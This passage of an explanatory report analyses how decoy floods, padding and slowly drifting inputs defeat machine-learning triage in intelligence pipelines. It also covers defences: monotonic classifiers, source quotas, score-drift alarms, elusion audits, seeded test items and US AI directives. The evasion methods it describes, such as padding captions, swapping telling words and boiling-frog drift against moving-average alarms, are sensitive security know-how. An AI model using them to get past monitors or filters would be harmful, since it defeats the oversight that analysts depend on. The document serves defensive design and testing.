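It is hard to choose how similar two tweets must be before a filter groups them. Shafee and colleagues measured the similarity between their decoys and real security tweets on a scale where 1 means the closest match. The decoys weren't about security, yet their average score was 0.62 and most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A limit of 0.5 would have grouped most of the decoys with real warnings. Raising it to 0.8 would have kept most of them out, but would also have separated more of the true paraphrases.

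Grouping a decoy with a real item can hide the real one. Suppose an adversary expects a report of a launcher at one station and first posts the same caption with another station's name. If software shows only the earliest item in each group, the user sees only the false location. Linking items in chains makes this easier. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* puts two texts in the same group if a series of similar texts connects them, even if the two are not very similar themselves, and keeps one text from each group. That is reasonable for training data, where losing a document does little harm. An intelligence pipeline should keep every member of the group and show where they differ in names, places and times.

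Grouping posts by meaning can also hide confirmation. Posts from two people who independently saw the launcher belong in one group because they describe the same event, but they are much stronger evidence than one post and its copy. The analyst's screen should therefore show how many separate origins each group has, as well as how many posts. Software can't always work out the origins, and it should label doubtful ones as unknown instead of counting them as independent.

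The groups also have to change when the agency learns more. *PUFFER* (2026) describes an index of near-copies for a growing collection from which operators can later withdraw material. If an agency withdraws a forged report, the pipeline should restore any genuine report that software had set aside as its duplicate, which it can do only if it kept the genuine report.

### Classifiers that padding can't fool

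Padding the launcher caption with family chat worked because the family words had negative weights. A monotonic classifier prevents this because adding content to an item cannot lower its score. In the simplest version, no word can have a negative weight, so the caption keeps its score of 4.5 however many family words the poster adds.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes an easy way to train such a classifier, which is to reset any negative weight to zero after each training step. The paper reports that when attackers could only add material, this cut evasion to zero for spam and almost zero for malware, even if they knew the whole model.

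The features have to be monotonic too. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a detector is safe from a given set of changes if those changes can only raise its features and higher features can only raise its score. A count of military words meets the first condition when the attacker can only add words, but the share of military words doesn't, because padding lowers it. The paper also proves that any detector safe from those changes can be rewritten in monotonic form, so no entirely different design avoids the restriction.

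Herzog and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test, on 224,965 apps from Google's store. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and measured the results from July 2022 to December 2024. The simulated attackers inserted up to 100 fragments of harmless code into each malicious app. The last column below shows the results when the attackers changed every malicious app and the operators retrained the detectors on some of the changed apps with correct labels.

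| Detector | Monotonic | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that then evaded an attacker-informed test | F1 with attacks and retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DREBIN (linear) | No | 0.305 | 100% | 0.000 |
| DRMD (neural network) | No | 0.436 | 100% | 0.323 |
| Herzog's best ordinary model | No | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.367 |
| MonoGBT (decision trees) | Yes | 0.239 | 0% | 0.239 |
| MalSets (Herzog's monotonic model) | Yes | 0.384 | 0% | 0.384 |

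The fourth column gives the share of detected malware that an attacker with full knowledge of the model got past it. The attacker got no app past any monotonic detector. But without attacks, MalSets scored 0.097 below Herzog's best ordinary model. With attacks and retraining, it led the best ordinary detector by only 0.017, or by 0.043 when the attacker also avoided the uncertain cases that operators check. Whether this protection is worth having depends on how often adversaries attack and how quickly operators get correct labels, which may take an intelligence agency a long time.

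The other monotonic detectors had F1 scores 18% to 65% lower than their ordinary versions. The monotonic detector in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) lost about 13% of its detection rate and found 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Making only part of a model monotonic can be worse than leaving it unrestricted. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of a neural network, F1 fell from 0.375 to 0.175 and the informed attacker still evaded detection every time.

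The loss occurs because a monotonic classifier can't use evidence that an item is harmless. In triage, the words "model kit" would no longer lower the score of a photograph of a toy launcher. If this doubled System 1's false-positive rate, the imagery analyst would find about half as much on a day without an attack.

There are two more reasons to expect less from monotonic classifiers in intelligence work than in malware detection. First, malware has to keep working, so its author can't easily remove the suspicious parts, but someone writing a caption can replace "launcher" with "long vehicle", and the guarantee doesn't cover removed words. Gimenez and colleagues suggest combining interchangeable features into one, which would help with known synonyms but not with a new code word. Second, Incer and colleagues assume that attackers have little reason to get harmless files flagged. Decoy makers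 do want harmless items flagged, and a monotonic classifier doesn't prevent this.

Microsoft has used monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its antivirus service since late 2018. It reports that they detect less malware overall, but that on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. An agency could do something similar by reserving part of the analysts' queue for items that only the monotonic classifier flags. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to logs that grow while a program runs, where new lines can only raise the score. If a discussion thread were scored this way, later chatter couldn't cancel out an early post about a launcher.

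### Does a readable rule help the adversary?

The obvious objection to transparent filters is that an adversary who reads the rule learns how to pass it, as Stick's author did with Snort's published attack patterns.

A filter's rule can be transparent to operators and auditors without being public. Operators need the full rule and the log of its decisions, and auditors need enough access to rerun past decisions. The public may need to know only that the agency limits how much each account can contribute, not that the limit is five.

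Secrecy provides some protection, and Herzog's results give a rough idea of how much. Averaged over the non-monotonic detectors, an attacker who knew everything about the model got 96% of detected malware past it. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts and added harmless code at random still succeeded 62% of the time. No detected malware got past the monotonic detectors, even when the attacker knew everything about them. Monotonic design therefore protected much better than secrecy against attacks that add code, though not against attacks that remove or replace features.

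An adversary can also learn a secret rule by testing it. Barni and colleagues describe this risk for watermarks, where a public detector lets attackers check each attempt to remove the mark. Microsoft runs many of its models on its own servers, so attackers must test against the live service, where the company can watch them. Outsiders seldom see an intelligence agency's verdicts, which protects its rules from testing, but the agency would lose that protection if it offered a public upload form that told senders why it had rejected their items.

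The value of keeping a filter rule secret depends on what an adversary who has read it must do to evade it. A list of banned phrases is nearly useless once public, because phrases are easy to change. An adversary who knows about near-copy detection has to reword every item, which now takes one request to a language model. An adversary who knows the quota needs more accounts. Secrecy therefore matters most for the phrase list and least for the quota.

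Changing a threshold at random adds little protection. Suppose the quota varies each day between three and seven, with each value equally likely, and an adversary sends five decoys from each of 200 accounts. On average, 880 decoys get through the filter instead of 1,000, and the analyst's finds rise from 0.53 to about 0.60. Genuine sources also lose items on days when the quota is low.

Random selection from the queue is more useful, because even an adversary who knows the policy can't know which items an analyst will open. If every decoy outscores every real image, an analyst who reads the top 80 and picks 20 at random from the rest still finds about one useful image every nine days, instead of none. Picking all 100 at random would find about five times as many, but the mixed queue keeps most of the benefit of ranking on normal days.

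### An order of filters

Filters that need few resources should generally run first, so that more demanding ones have less to process. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes this arrangement in antivirus software, with light models on the user's device and further models in the cloud. A reasonable order for the channel that carried the launcher photograph would be as follows.

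| Step | Action | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-copies | Group exact and near-copies, and keep every member | Paraphrases, translations and the first copy of any fake |
| 2. Source quota | Quarantine groups above each account's limit | Floods from many accounts, and fakes from hijacked trusted ones |
| 3. Classifiers | Flag items that either an ordinary or a monotonic classifier selects | Decoys; real items may be missed if the poster replaced the telling words |
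| 4. Meaning | Group flagged items about the same event and show their separate origins | Decoys that each describe a different event |
| 5. Queue | Send most items to analysts by score and some at random | Fakes that convince the analyst |

Software can check signatures on arrival, but an item with a valid signature should get a label and still go through the other steps. If the agency uses a language model to close items, the policy that limits the model belongs between steps four and five.

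Suppose an adversary sends 1,000 decoys, 20 from each of 50 accounts. If grouping near-copies reduces each account's decoys to eight groups, the quota admits five per account, or 250 in all. System 1 flags about 243 of these, and the analyst finds 1.4 useful images among the 100 they read each day. If grouping by meaning then reduces the 243 to 60, the analyst finds 2.3. But if the adversary sends five decoys from each of 200 accounts, every one about a different event, near-copy grouping and the quota remove none. System 1 flags 970, grouping by meaning doesn't reduce that number, and the analyst is back to finding 0.53 useful images a day.

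## How can operators tell that the pipeline is failing?

Every filter in that sequence discards some useful items without any visible sign. Analysts can report false positives, but when triage misses a launcher, their screens look the same as if no launcher had moved.

Operators can count how many useful items analysts find, but the count is hard to interpret. If the imagery analyst in RAND's example goes from three finds a day to one and a half, triage may have lost half its recall, decoys may be using up the analyst's time, or the adversary may have moved fewer launchers. To help distinguish these explanations, operators can track the volume from each source and changes in the classifier's scores, audit discarded items at random, and seed the input with known test items.

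### Counting items by source

The simplest check is to compare the number of items from each source with the usual number for that source. If a ground station that supplies 50 of the 10,000 daily images fails, the total falls by only 0.5%, which is easy to miss, but the station's own count falls to zero. Operators should also count items after each step. If 10,000 images arrive and only 9,600 get a score, software has lost the other 400 before a classifier could accept or reject them.

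Lawyers do something similar when they suspect that the other side has not handed over all its relevant documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for specialists in electronic evidence, suggests looking for gaps in the dates and for people who have unusually many or few documents compared with similar colleagues. Comparing similar sources would also help an intelligence agency tell a blocked crawler, which quietens one channel, from a public holiday, which quietens every channel in a region.

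Operators can detect broken feeds and floods by tracking how many images the pipeline flags. A flood of 1,000 decoys raises the number from 206 to 1,176. But operators would be unlikely to notice if an adversary disguised all ten of the day's useful images, because the number flagged would fall by only about six, and it commonly varies by 14 by chance.

### Measuring a change in the scores

A classifier's scores can shift before anyone knows whether its decisions have become worse. To measure the shift, operators can sort the scores into bands and compare each band's share of items with its share in a reference period when the pipeline worked well. One suitable statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

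distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p is a band's share in the reference period and q is its share today. The distance is the smallest share of items that would have to change bands for the two periods to match. It is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the two periods have no band in common.

The scores below are invented. They cover RAND's 10,000 images on a normal day and on the same day with 1,000 decoys added, 970 of which score in the top band.

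| Score | Normal day | Share | With decoys | Share | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.25 | 8,500 | 85.0% | 8,500 | 77.3% | 7.7 points |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 300 | 3.0% | 330 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Above 0.75 | 200 | 2.0% | 1,170 | 10.6% | 8.6 points |

The differences add up to about 17.3 points, so the distance is 0.086. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.004 on a day with 10,000 unrelated images, so the flood stands out. The distance would not reveal missed items, because it would be only 0.0006 even if all six useful images that triage normally flags dropped from the top band to the bottom one.

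No single alarm level suits every pipeline. Canale used the same statistic to compare how computing jobs ended in his simulated network and in a real Google log. He treated a distance of 0.036 as a good match, although it is nine times the distance expected by chance in the imagery example. Operators should therefore set the level from the pipeline's own history, including days when it snowed or a new sensor was introduced.

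An ordinary change in the input can shift the scores drastically. Canale tested MalConv, a malware classifier that reads a file's raw bytes, and found it nearly perfect on programs built with familiar software tools. When he left one family of tools out of the training data, MalConv gave 18% of the harmless programs built with those tools a score above 0.999, and any threshold strict enough to keep false positives to 1% caught no malware. An operator watching the scores would have noticed the shift immediately, but would still have had to open some of the files to learn that the high scores were wrong.

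Scores can also stay the same while the classifier gets worse. If an adversary starts moving launchers inside ordinary freight wagons, the photographs hardly change and still score as freight, even though the correct label for some of them has changed.

### Auditing what triage discarded

To find missed items, auditors have to check what the pipeline discarded. There is too much to read in full, so they read a random sample. This method, called an elusion test, comes from litigation, where lawyers use software to sort millions of documents and then check a sample of those it rejected. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed.

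If a share p of the discarded items is useful, a random sample of n discarded items contains no useful ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. An auditor who finds nothing useful in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of the discarded items are useful.

In RAND's example, ten useful images arrive in a day and triage discards 9,794 images. If an auditor checks 1,500 of the discards and finds nothing useful, the auditor can conclude only that less than about 0.2% of the discards are useful. That limit is about 20 images, so triage could have missed all ten useful ones. If it had, a sample of 1,500 would still contain none of them about 19% of the time.

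The audit would also take up all of the analyst's reading time for 15 days. To show that triage misses no more than one useful image a day, the analyst would have to check about 29,000 discarded images and find no useful ones, which would take nearly 300 days.

Lawyers face the same problem. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes an "odd fixation" in their field with samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that such margins mangle the statistics and that "a random sample of size 2,400" would be clearer. A two-point margin may be good enough when a tenth of the documents are relevant, but in RAND's example it is twenty times the share of useful images.

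Small audits also tend to overestimate the filter's recall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. If auditors read 100 of the documents it found and 100 of the 100,000 it rejected, their estimates of recall would average 31%. In about one audit in twenty, they would find no relevant documents in the rejected sample and estimate recall at 100%. Webber points out that people who audit their own work therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

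An audit can detect errors only in the set of documents it samples. *Gen AI TAR*, by Cameron, describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 reviewers sorted 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, using software that learned from their decisions. A sample of the software's discards, called an elusion sample, contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert who didn't know the earlier decisions then read a random sample of the whole collection, which put recall at 64%. Reviewers had opened relevant documents and wrongly rejected them, and the software had learned from their mistakes. Cameron advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but he also cites two large US cases in which judges refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

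An intelligence agency should sample items from every place where a useful one can be lost. That includes near-copies that software set aside, quarantined items, alerts that a language model closed and items that an analyst opened and dismissed. The people reviewing the sample shouldn't know which pile an item came from. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that if they know or can guess the earlier decision, there is no limit to how far off the estimate may be. Mixing discarded items with flagged ones would make that decision harder to guess.

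Auditors can find more of the useful images that triage missed by sampling some groups of discards more heavily than others. Suppose half of the 3.8 useful images that triage misses each day are among the 500 discards that scored just below the threshold. Reviewing those 500 would turn up 1.9 useful images on average, ten times as many as reviewing 500 at random. A well-disguised launcher may have a very low score, though, so auditors should still sample some of the lowest-scoring discards. They also have to weight each group's results by the group's size when they estimate recall.

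Even a small audit of the discards is worth doing, because it can reveal a kind of miss nobody had thought of. If an auditor finds one launcher under a type of net that the classifier doesn't recognise, operators can search the remaining discards for that type of net.

### Seeding known items

Auditing the discards is inefficient because so few of them are useful. Seeding avoids this problem because operators add test images to the input that they already know are useful. If they add 100 and triage flags 62, they can estimate recall at 62%, with a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 10 points either way. If triage flags only 31 of a later batch of 100, recall has clearly fallen.

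Software can remove the seeds straight after triage so that analysts lose no time on them. Leaving some in the queue also tests whether analysts recognise them, but an analyst then has to read each one. The remaining seeds make targets less rare, which helps people miss fewer of them.

The best evidence on seeding comes from airports, where it tests security officers rather than classifiers. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of a few bags and records whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who did better on these tests were also more likely to catch people whom the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. An earlier study had found a modest correlation between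 the two kinds of performance in one dataset and none in another.

Scoring individual officers reliably takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues found that after about 100 seeds per officer, 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences rather than luck. They recommend at least 80% if a poor score has consequences for the officer. By their formula, that would take about 170 seeds. The seeds also had to be hard enough that officers missed more than one in ten.

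Seeds that are easier to detect than real items make recall look better than it is. At one airport, the added object lay at an unnatural angle to the rest of the bag in about one image in six, which made it easier to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that without this flaw officers would have missed 12.8% of the seeds instead of 11.7%. An intelligence agency's bias could easily be much larger, because its obvious source of seeds is old cases, which the classifier may have been trained on. In Canale's tests, seeds drawn from the attack types used to tune his recommended pipeline would have overstated its recall for newer types fivefold.

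A separate team should therefore write the seeds, replace them regularly and disguise some of them as an adversary would. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its test images each year. Results for familiar and unfamiliar types of seed should stay separate, because a combined average depends on how many of each the team wrote.

Seeds also need realistic metadata. Canale tested whether software could pick out his simulated attacks without using information about what happened in them. The software scored 0.50 using identifiers alone, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect, and slightly higher using the records' format (0.61) or timing (0.63). An agency could run the same test by training a classifier to separate seeds from real items using only their metadata. If the classifier succeeds, the pipeline may be recognising seeds in the same way.

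To avoid confusion, airport screening systems immediately show the officer whether a reported threat was a seed. If it was, the officer checks the same bag again without it. An intelligence pipeline needs to separate seeds from real items more strictly, because a seeded launcher that gets into a report could lead to a military operation. Operators should keep a list of seeds outside the pipeline and give each seed an ordinary item number, so that nothing in the item identifies it as a seed. Software should check that list before an item joins other evidence, directs a sensor, affects a source's rating or enters a report. The software should track seeds by item number rather than by text, because translating or summarizing an item changes its wording.

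The seeds must also stay out of the training data. A model that trains on them gets better at recognising seeds, so measured recall rises even if the model is no better at finding launchers. The trusted test set used to check retrained models needs the same protection.

### Attacks that move slowly

Many alarms are set using recent data as the measure of what is normal. An adversary can defeat them by changing the data only slightly each day. Suppose an alarm sounds when a channel's volume is 50% above its average for the previous seven days. If the adversary raises the volume by 5% a day, each day's volume is only about 21% above that average, and the alarm doesn't sound. After 48 days, the channel carries ten times as many items as it did at the start.

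An alarm that compared each day with the original volume would sound on day nine. Operators prefer moving averages because real traffic grows too, so a fixed reference eventually causes false alarms. They can use both, as long as a person finds out why the volume has grown before resetting the fixed reference.

In 2009, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in software that learned the normal traffic of a large computer network and raised an alarm at anything unusual. Their simulated attacker added a little meaningless traffic at first and more each week. Each time the software relearned what was normal, it counted some of the extra traffic as normal too, until it was much less likely to notice a real attack. The researchers called this a boiling-frog attack and proposed defending against it with a version of the software that gave extreme values less influence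 on what counted as normal.

In Canale's 2026 simulation, the pipeline gave less weight to rules that fired often, so a sudden wave of harmless new programs made it miss nearly all attacks that used unfamiliar programs. An adversary who raised the number of firings slowly could presumably get the same result without a sudden change for anyone to notice.

Seeds are a better defence because their correct labels don't depend on recent data, but detecting a small decline takes many of them. In the Lisbon retraining experiment, recall fell from 93% in the first round to 90% in the third. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, operators would need about 1,350 seeds in each of the two rounds. By the fourth round, recall had fallen to 85%, and about 240 seeds per round would be enough to detect the drop from 93%. As when checking a retrained model, operators should compare each round with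 the first, not the previous one.

### Responding to an alarm

Ish and colleagues, writing about intelligence specifically, recommend that agencies keep collecting test data after a system enters service and measure its performance regularly. They also suggest asking whether analysts still use the system as its designers expected. This is expert advice, not a result from a working agency. The rest of the response described here comes mostly from software operations, where companies that run large online services set numerical targets and plan what to do when they miss one. There is little public evidence of how well these methods work in an intelligence agency.

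The targets below are illustrative. They assume that RAND's imagery team has matched its threshold to its review capacity and that recall is still 62%.

| Check | Frequency | Target or normal result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds that triage flags | 100 a week | About 62 | 50 or fewer |
| Wait before an analyst opens a flagged item | Daily | Under one day | Over two days |
| Distance between today's scores and the reference | Daily | Below 0.01 | Above 0.03 |
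| Volume from each source | Daily | Within its usual range | None, or three times the usual volume |
| Useful items among random discards | 5 discards a day | None in most months | Any |

The alarm for seeds would sound falsely about once in two years, but it would almost certainly sound in the first week after recall halved. Operators need a separate target for delay because triage can flag every launcher and still fail if nobody opens the photograph until the train has gone. After one day of a flood that adds 970 flagged decoys a day, the team would be more than nine days behind.

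False alarms add up when many sources are monitored. If each of 40 sources has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, operators would get at least one on about a third of days. It makes sense to call someone out at night only for alarms from the seed and delay checks, and to leave the other checks for a daily review.

The checks need a reserved share of review capacity. If the analyst spends five of the 100 daily readings on random discards and five on seeds, they find 2.7 useful images a day instead of 3.0. Managers will be tempted to take those ten readings back during a flood, which is when they most need to know what triage is missing.

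If the classifier fails, operators can switch to a simpler filter with readable rules and source quotas. They will lose some recall. Canale's tuned rules found about a quarter fewer attacks than his best pipeline at the same limit on false alarms. The simpler filter should always run in the background and be tested with the same seeds, so that staff know its recall before they depend on it. An adversary who has learned to evade the simpler filter might set off an alarm on purpose to force the switch.

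When a retrained model causes the failure, operators can go back to an earlier version if they kept it with its threshold, lookup tables and a record of its training data. After a slow attack, the last sound version may be months old and lack training on newer subjects. Going back does not fix a flood or a false date, since neither comes from the model.

Once triage works again, software should rerun it on everything discarded during the incident. This is possible only if the agency kept the discards and recorded which version rejected each one. Suppose recall was 31% instead of 62% for 30 days. Triage would have missed about 93 useful images that it normally flags. The restored filter might flag as many as 6,000 useless images along with those 93, and the analyst would need two months to read them all. The team would have to start with the images that could still change a decision, and warn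 the readers of any report from that month that relied on the absence of launchers.

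## How are these systems tested, and what do official rules require?

Testing before deployment can catch failures earlier than monitoring, which detects them only after they have started. This works only if testers run the whole pipeline, because useful items can disappear between parts that each pass their own tests.

Suppose a translation model gets 95% of words right in its test, and a classifier finds 62% of the launchers mentioned in human-translated captions. If the translation errors are mostly in rare technical words, the model might translate "launcher" as "trailer" in half of the relevant captions. The classifier could then miss nearly all of those, reducing recall to about 31%, even though both test results were correct.

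Agencies are automating more consecutive steps of the intelligence pipeline. Eric Miller, an open-source intelligence adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told ExecutiveBiz that the agency wants AI to sift tens of millions of pieces of data. He said sending out the resulting reports would be "another automated process".

### A test of the whole pipeline

Testers can replay an archive of past input whose useful items they already know. Before they start, they should write down the threshold, any rule for changing it, and how many items analysts may read per day. Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers makes the pipeline look better than it is, and so does letting analysts read more than the daily limit. If managers let the imagery analyst in RAND's example read 571 images during a flood of 1,000 decoys, the test would still show the usual three finds.

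The testers then change one condition at a time and count the useful images the analyst finds. The table shows possible results of such a test for System 1 and an analyst who reads 100 images a day.

| Condition changed | Classifier's recall | False-positive rate | Useful images found per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Twice as many useless images | 62% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 decoys added, of which 97% pass | 62% | 11% | 0.53 |
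| 40% of all images lose their location | 62% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 80% of useful images and 40% of useless ones lose their location | 62% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Half of the useful images show a new type of launcher | 37% | 2% | 1.8 |

The metadata rows assume that the pipeline sets aside images without a location and nobody reads them that day. Removing locations at random does no harm here, because the 124 flagged images that remain are still more than the analyst can read and contain the same share of useful ones. In practice, useful images may lose their locations more often than others. For example, a messaging app may strip the location from a witness's photograph while a news agency's pictures keep theirs. Testers should therefore copy the pattern of missing fields from real input.

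The last row assumes that recall for the new launcher falls by the same proportion as it did for new attack types in Canale's simulation. A test of the classifier alone would show this drop, and would show the effect of decoys if testers included some. Its results would not change if the number of useless images doubled or the locations disappeared.

Changing one condition at a time shows which change caused the harm, but it can miss failures that arise only when changes are combined. For example, a source quota fails if the decoys arrive with no account name, because the software must either admit them all or hold every image without a name. A final run should combine changes that an adversary could cause at the same time.

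The number of useful images found also varies by chance from day to day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half, testers would need to replay about 12 days under each condition. Detecting a 10% drop would take about 350 days under each condition, and at ten useful images a day, testers would need about 3,500 images that the agency already knows to be useful. Such tests are therefore suited to finding large failures. Software can simulate which images the analyst opens, but measuring how many useful ones analysts recognise requires real analysts.

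### Choosing the measure before building

Ish and colleagues advise agencies to choose a measure of success before anyone builds the system, because engineers make every later design choice to improve that measure. If a contract rewards accuracy, the supplier has a reason to deliver System 2, which is more accurate than System 1 but finds a third as many useful images.

They also advise agencies to retune the threshold regularly, since the best setting depends on how much analysts read. If analysts start using the system for another purpose, agencies may need to replace the measure itself.

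They consider matching human performance a poor general target because it sets a minimum and doesn't show how much value the system adds. They found it harder to set good measures for software that translates or summarises than for software that ranks items. Evaluators can estimate how a badly ranked item affects an analyst's day, but the effect of a badly translated sentence depends on everything that happens to it afterwards. Replaying the whole pipeline partly avoids this difficulty because it counts the useful items lost to bad translations without putting a value on each mistake.

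### Directives that bind US agencies

US intelligence agencies must follow directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). One of these, *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, covers the reports that analysts write. Analysts should describe anything that affects the quality of their sources, which can include "possible denial and deception" and the "age and continued currency of information". Those phrases cover decoys and outdated records, but the standards don't apply to triage software. An analyst can correctly describe every source in a report without knowing that the software discarded a better one. Agencies must also regularly review finished reports, but a reviewer who sees only the report can't find the discarded item either.

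ODNI's directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires AI systems to be "auditable for performance" and each agency to audit its own periodically. Agencies must test for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals they choose. They must also record each model in a central registry and let staff challenge or reject the model's recommendations.

The directive sets no minimum recall and does not mention flooding or review capacity, so an agency could apparently meet these duties by retesting the classifier on ordinary data. Staff need permission from the agency's chief AI officer before they use "malicious techniques" against its AI, so a flood test would probably require that permission.

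Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources. Such a notice would help in cases like the false report about the Chinese ship. But the directive may not have applied to that report, because it covers intelligence agencies and the analyst worked in special operations.

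### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memo ordering defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden-era memo NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This complicates the AI directive, because ODNI told agencies to follow risk rules that had to include the restrictions and minimum practices set under NSM-25.

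The duties to audit and test are in the directive's own text, so they probably still apply. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in July 2026, though that copy is on an archive site and doesn't prove the directive's current status. The directive also cites laws that a presidential memo can't repeal. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, an unofficial summary, one law requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep rules on AI up to date. The status of the minimum practices is much less clear.

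The new memo also sets testing duties. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable and robust. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which could easily include a flood of data. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help testers, because a test result is weak evidence of how a model performs after the supplier has changed it.

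However, the memo sets no performance targets. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from adversarial attacks, but its public text never uses the term again. It binds agencies without giving outsiders a right to enforce it in court.

The memo set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for a new policy on governing AI in national-security systems, but no public copy was found. Standard test methods, which agencies may keep secret, were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The deadline for speeding up purchases of advanced models was the same day, so agencies could start buying faster before they agree on how to test what they buy. The memo also orders agencies to start sharing models and data. A model that one agency has tested may then go to another where useful items are rarer or analysts have less time, and the earlier test results would not show how many useful items those analysts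 will find.

### Guidance without legal force

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, publishes AI 100-2, a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An "integrity violation," such as evasion, makes a model produce wrong outputs, while an "availability breakdown" stops people from getting timely and reliable service from it. Flooding fits best under availability, but testers who measure only whether the software stays up will miss cases where it runs perfectly while the analysts fall behind.

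In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The agencies recommend tracking provenance and using digital signatures to detect changes, though a valid signature doesn't show that a date is correct.

The joint guidance is not a legal requirement, and neither is the advice on prompt injection from Britain's NCSC, one of the partners.

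A commission on AI and national security made similar recommendations to Congress in 2021. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the commission's recommended practices, which include monitoring and maintaining a system after it enters service. Horvitz and colleagues described these practices as a minimum and warned that organisations often struggle to turn broad principles into specific actions.

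### The dispute over speed

CIA director John Ratcliffe argued for speed at a technology conference on 30 June 2026, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the agency now aims to complete most commercial technology purchases within six months. The agency had made nearly 400 purchases since the new process began, which Ratcliffe said would previously have taken several years.

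The administration blames the earlier rules for some of the delay. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memo as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The contrast is easy to exaggerate. ODNI's directive from the last days of the Biden administration also aimed to "accelerate and increase" adoption, and the new memo still requires testing.

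In RAND's example, waiting 90 days for test results before using System 1 would mean missing about 260 useful images. The filter still helps during a flood of 1,000 decoys a day, so a manager could reasonably want to use it immediately.

In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Central Intelligence Agency Director John Ratcliffe* (2026), Ratcliffe also credited technology with helping to find an American airman shot down over Iran, a search he compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. The case suggests that the tools can be valuable under pressure, but a single success does not show how often they miss something.

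The calculation for RAND's analyst assumes that the filter only changes which images the analyst reads. The risk is much greater if the agency also cuts staff, lets software close items, or treats an empty queue as evidence that no launcher has moved. The calculation also uses recall and false-positive rates that nobody would know without testing.

Ratcliffe's answer to the risk is to experiment and "course correct". That works for errors that users notice, such as useless items in the queue, but not for missed launchers unless the agency also uses seeded items or audits what triage discarded.

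Speeding up one stage can also overload the next. The Cipher Brief warns that faster collection can overwhelm coordination between agencies, and that automated analysis can outpace the people who validate it. An analyst may get an answer in seconds and then wait days for approval. The piece gives no test data, but the concern fits the formula for review capacity. According to the piece, CIA analysts are still working out how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings.

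Some critics worry more about rights than about missed items. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a US privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. A flood test would not address that complaint, because a pipeline can find every useful item and still collect data unlawfully.

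An agency could release a system in steps and still get much of the benefit of speed. At first the software would only suggest a reading order, while analysts spent part of each day on items picked at random. After passing a flood test, the software could start hiding items. The memo's planned test range for national-security AI would be a natural place to run that test, if Congress funds the range.

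### Public audits

We found no public audit or evaluation that measures how a deployed intelligence pipeline performs under flooding. The closest known review, the inspectors general's 2022 evaluation of the NSA's use of AI, was not public when the ACLU requested it in 2024. Project Maven's published accuracy figures measure how well it recognises objects, not how well it finds useful images in an overloaded queue.

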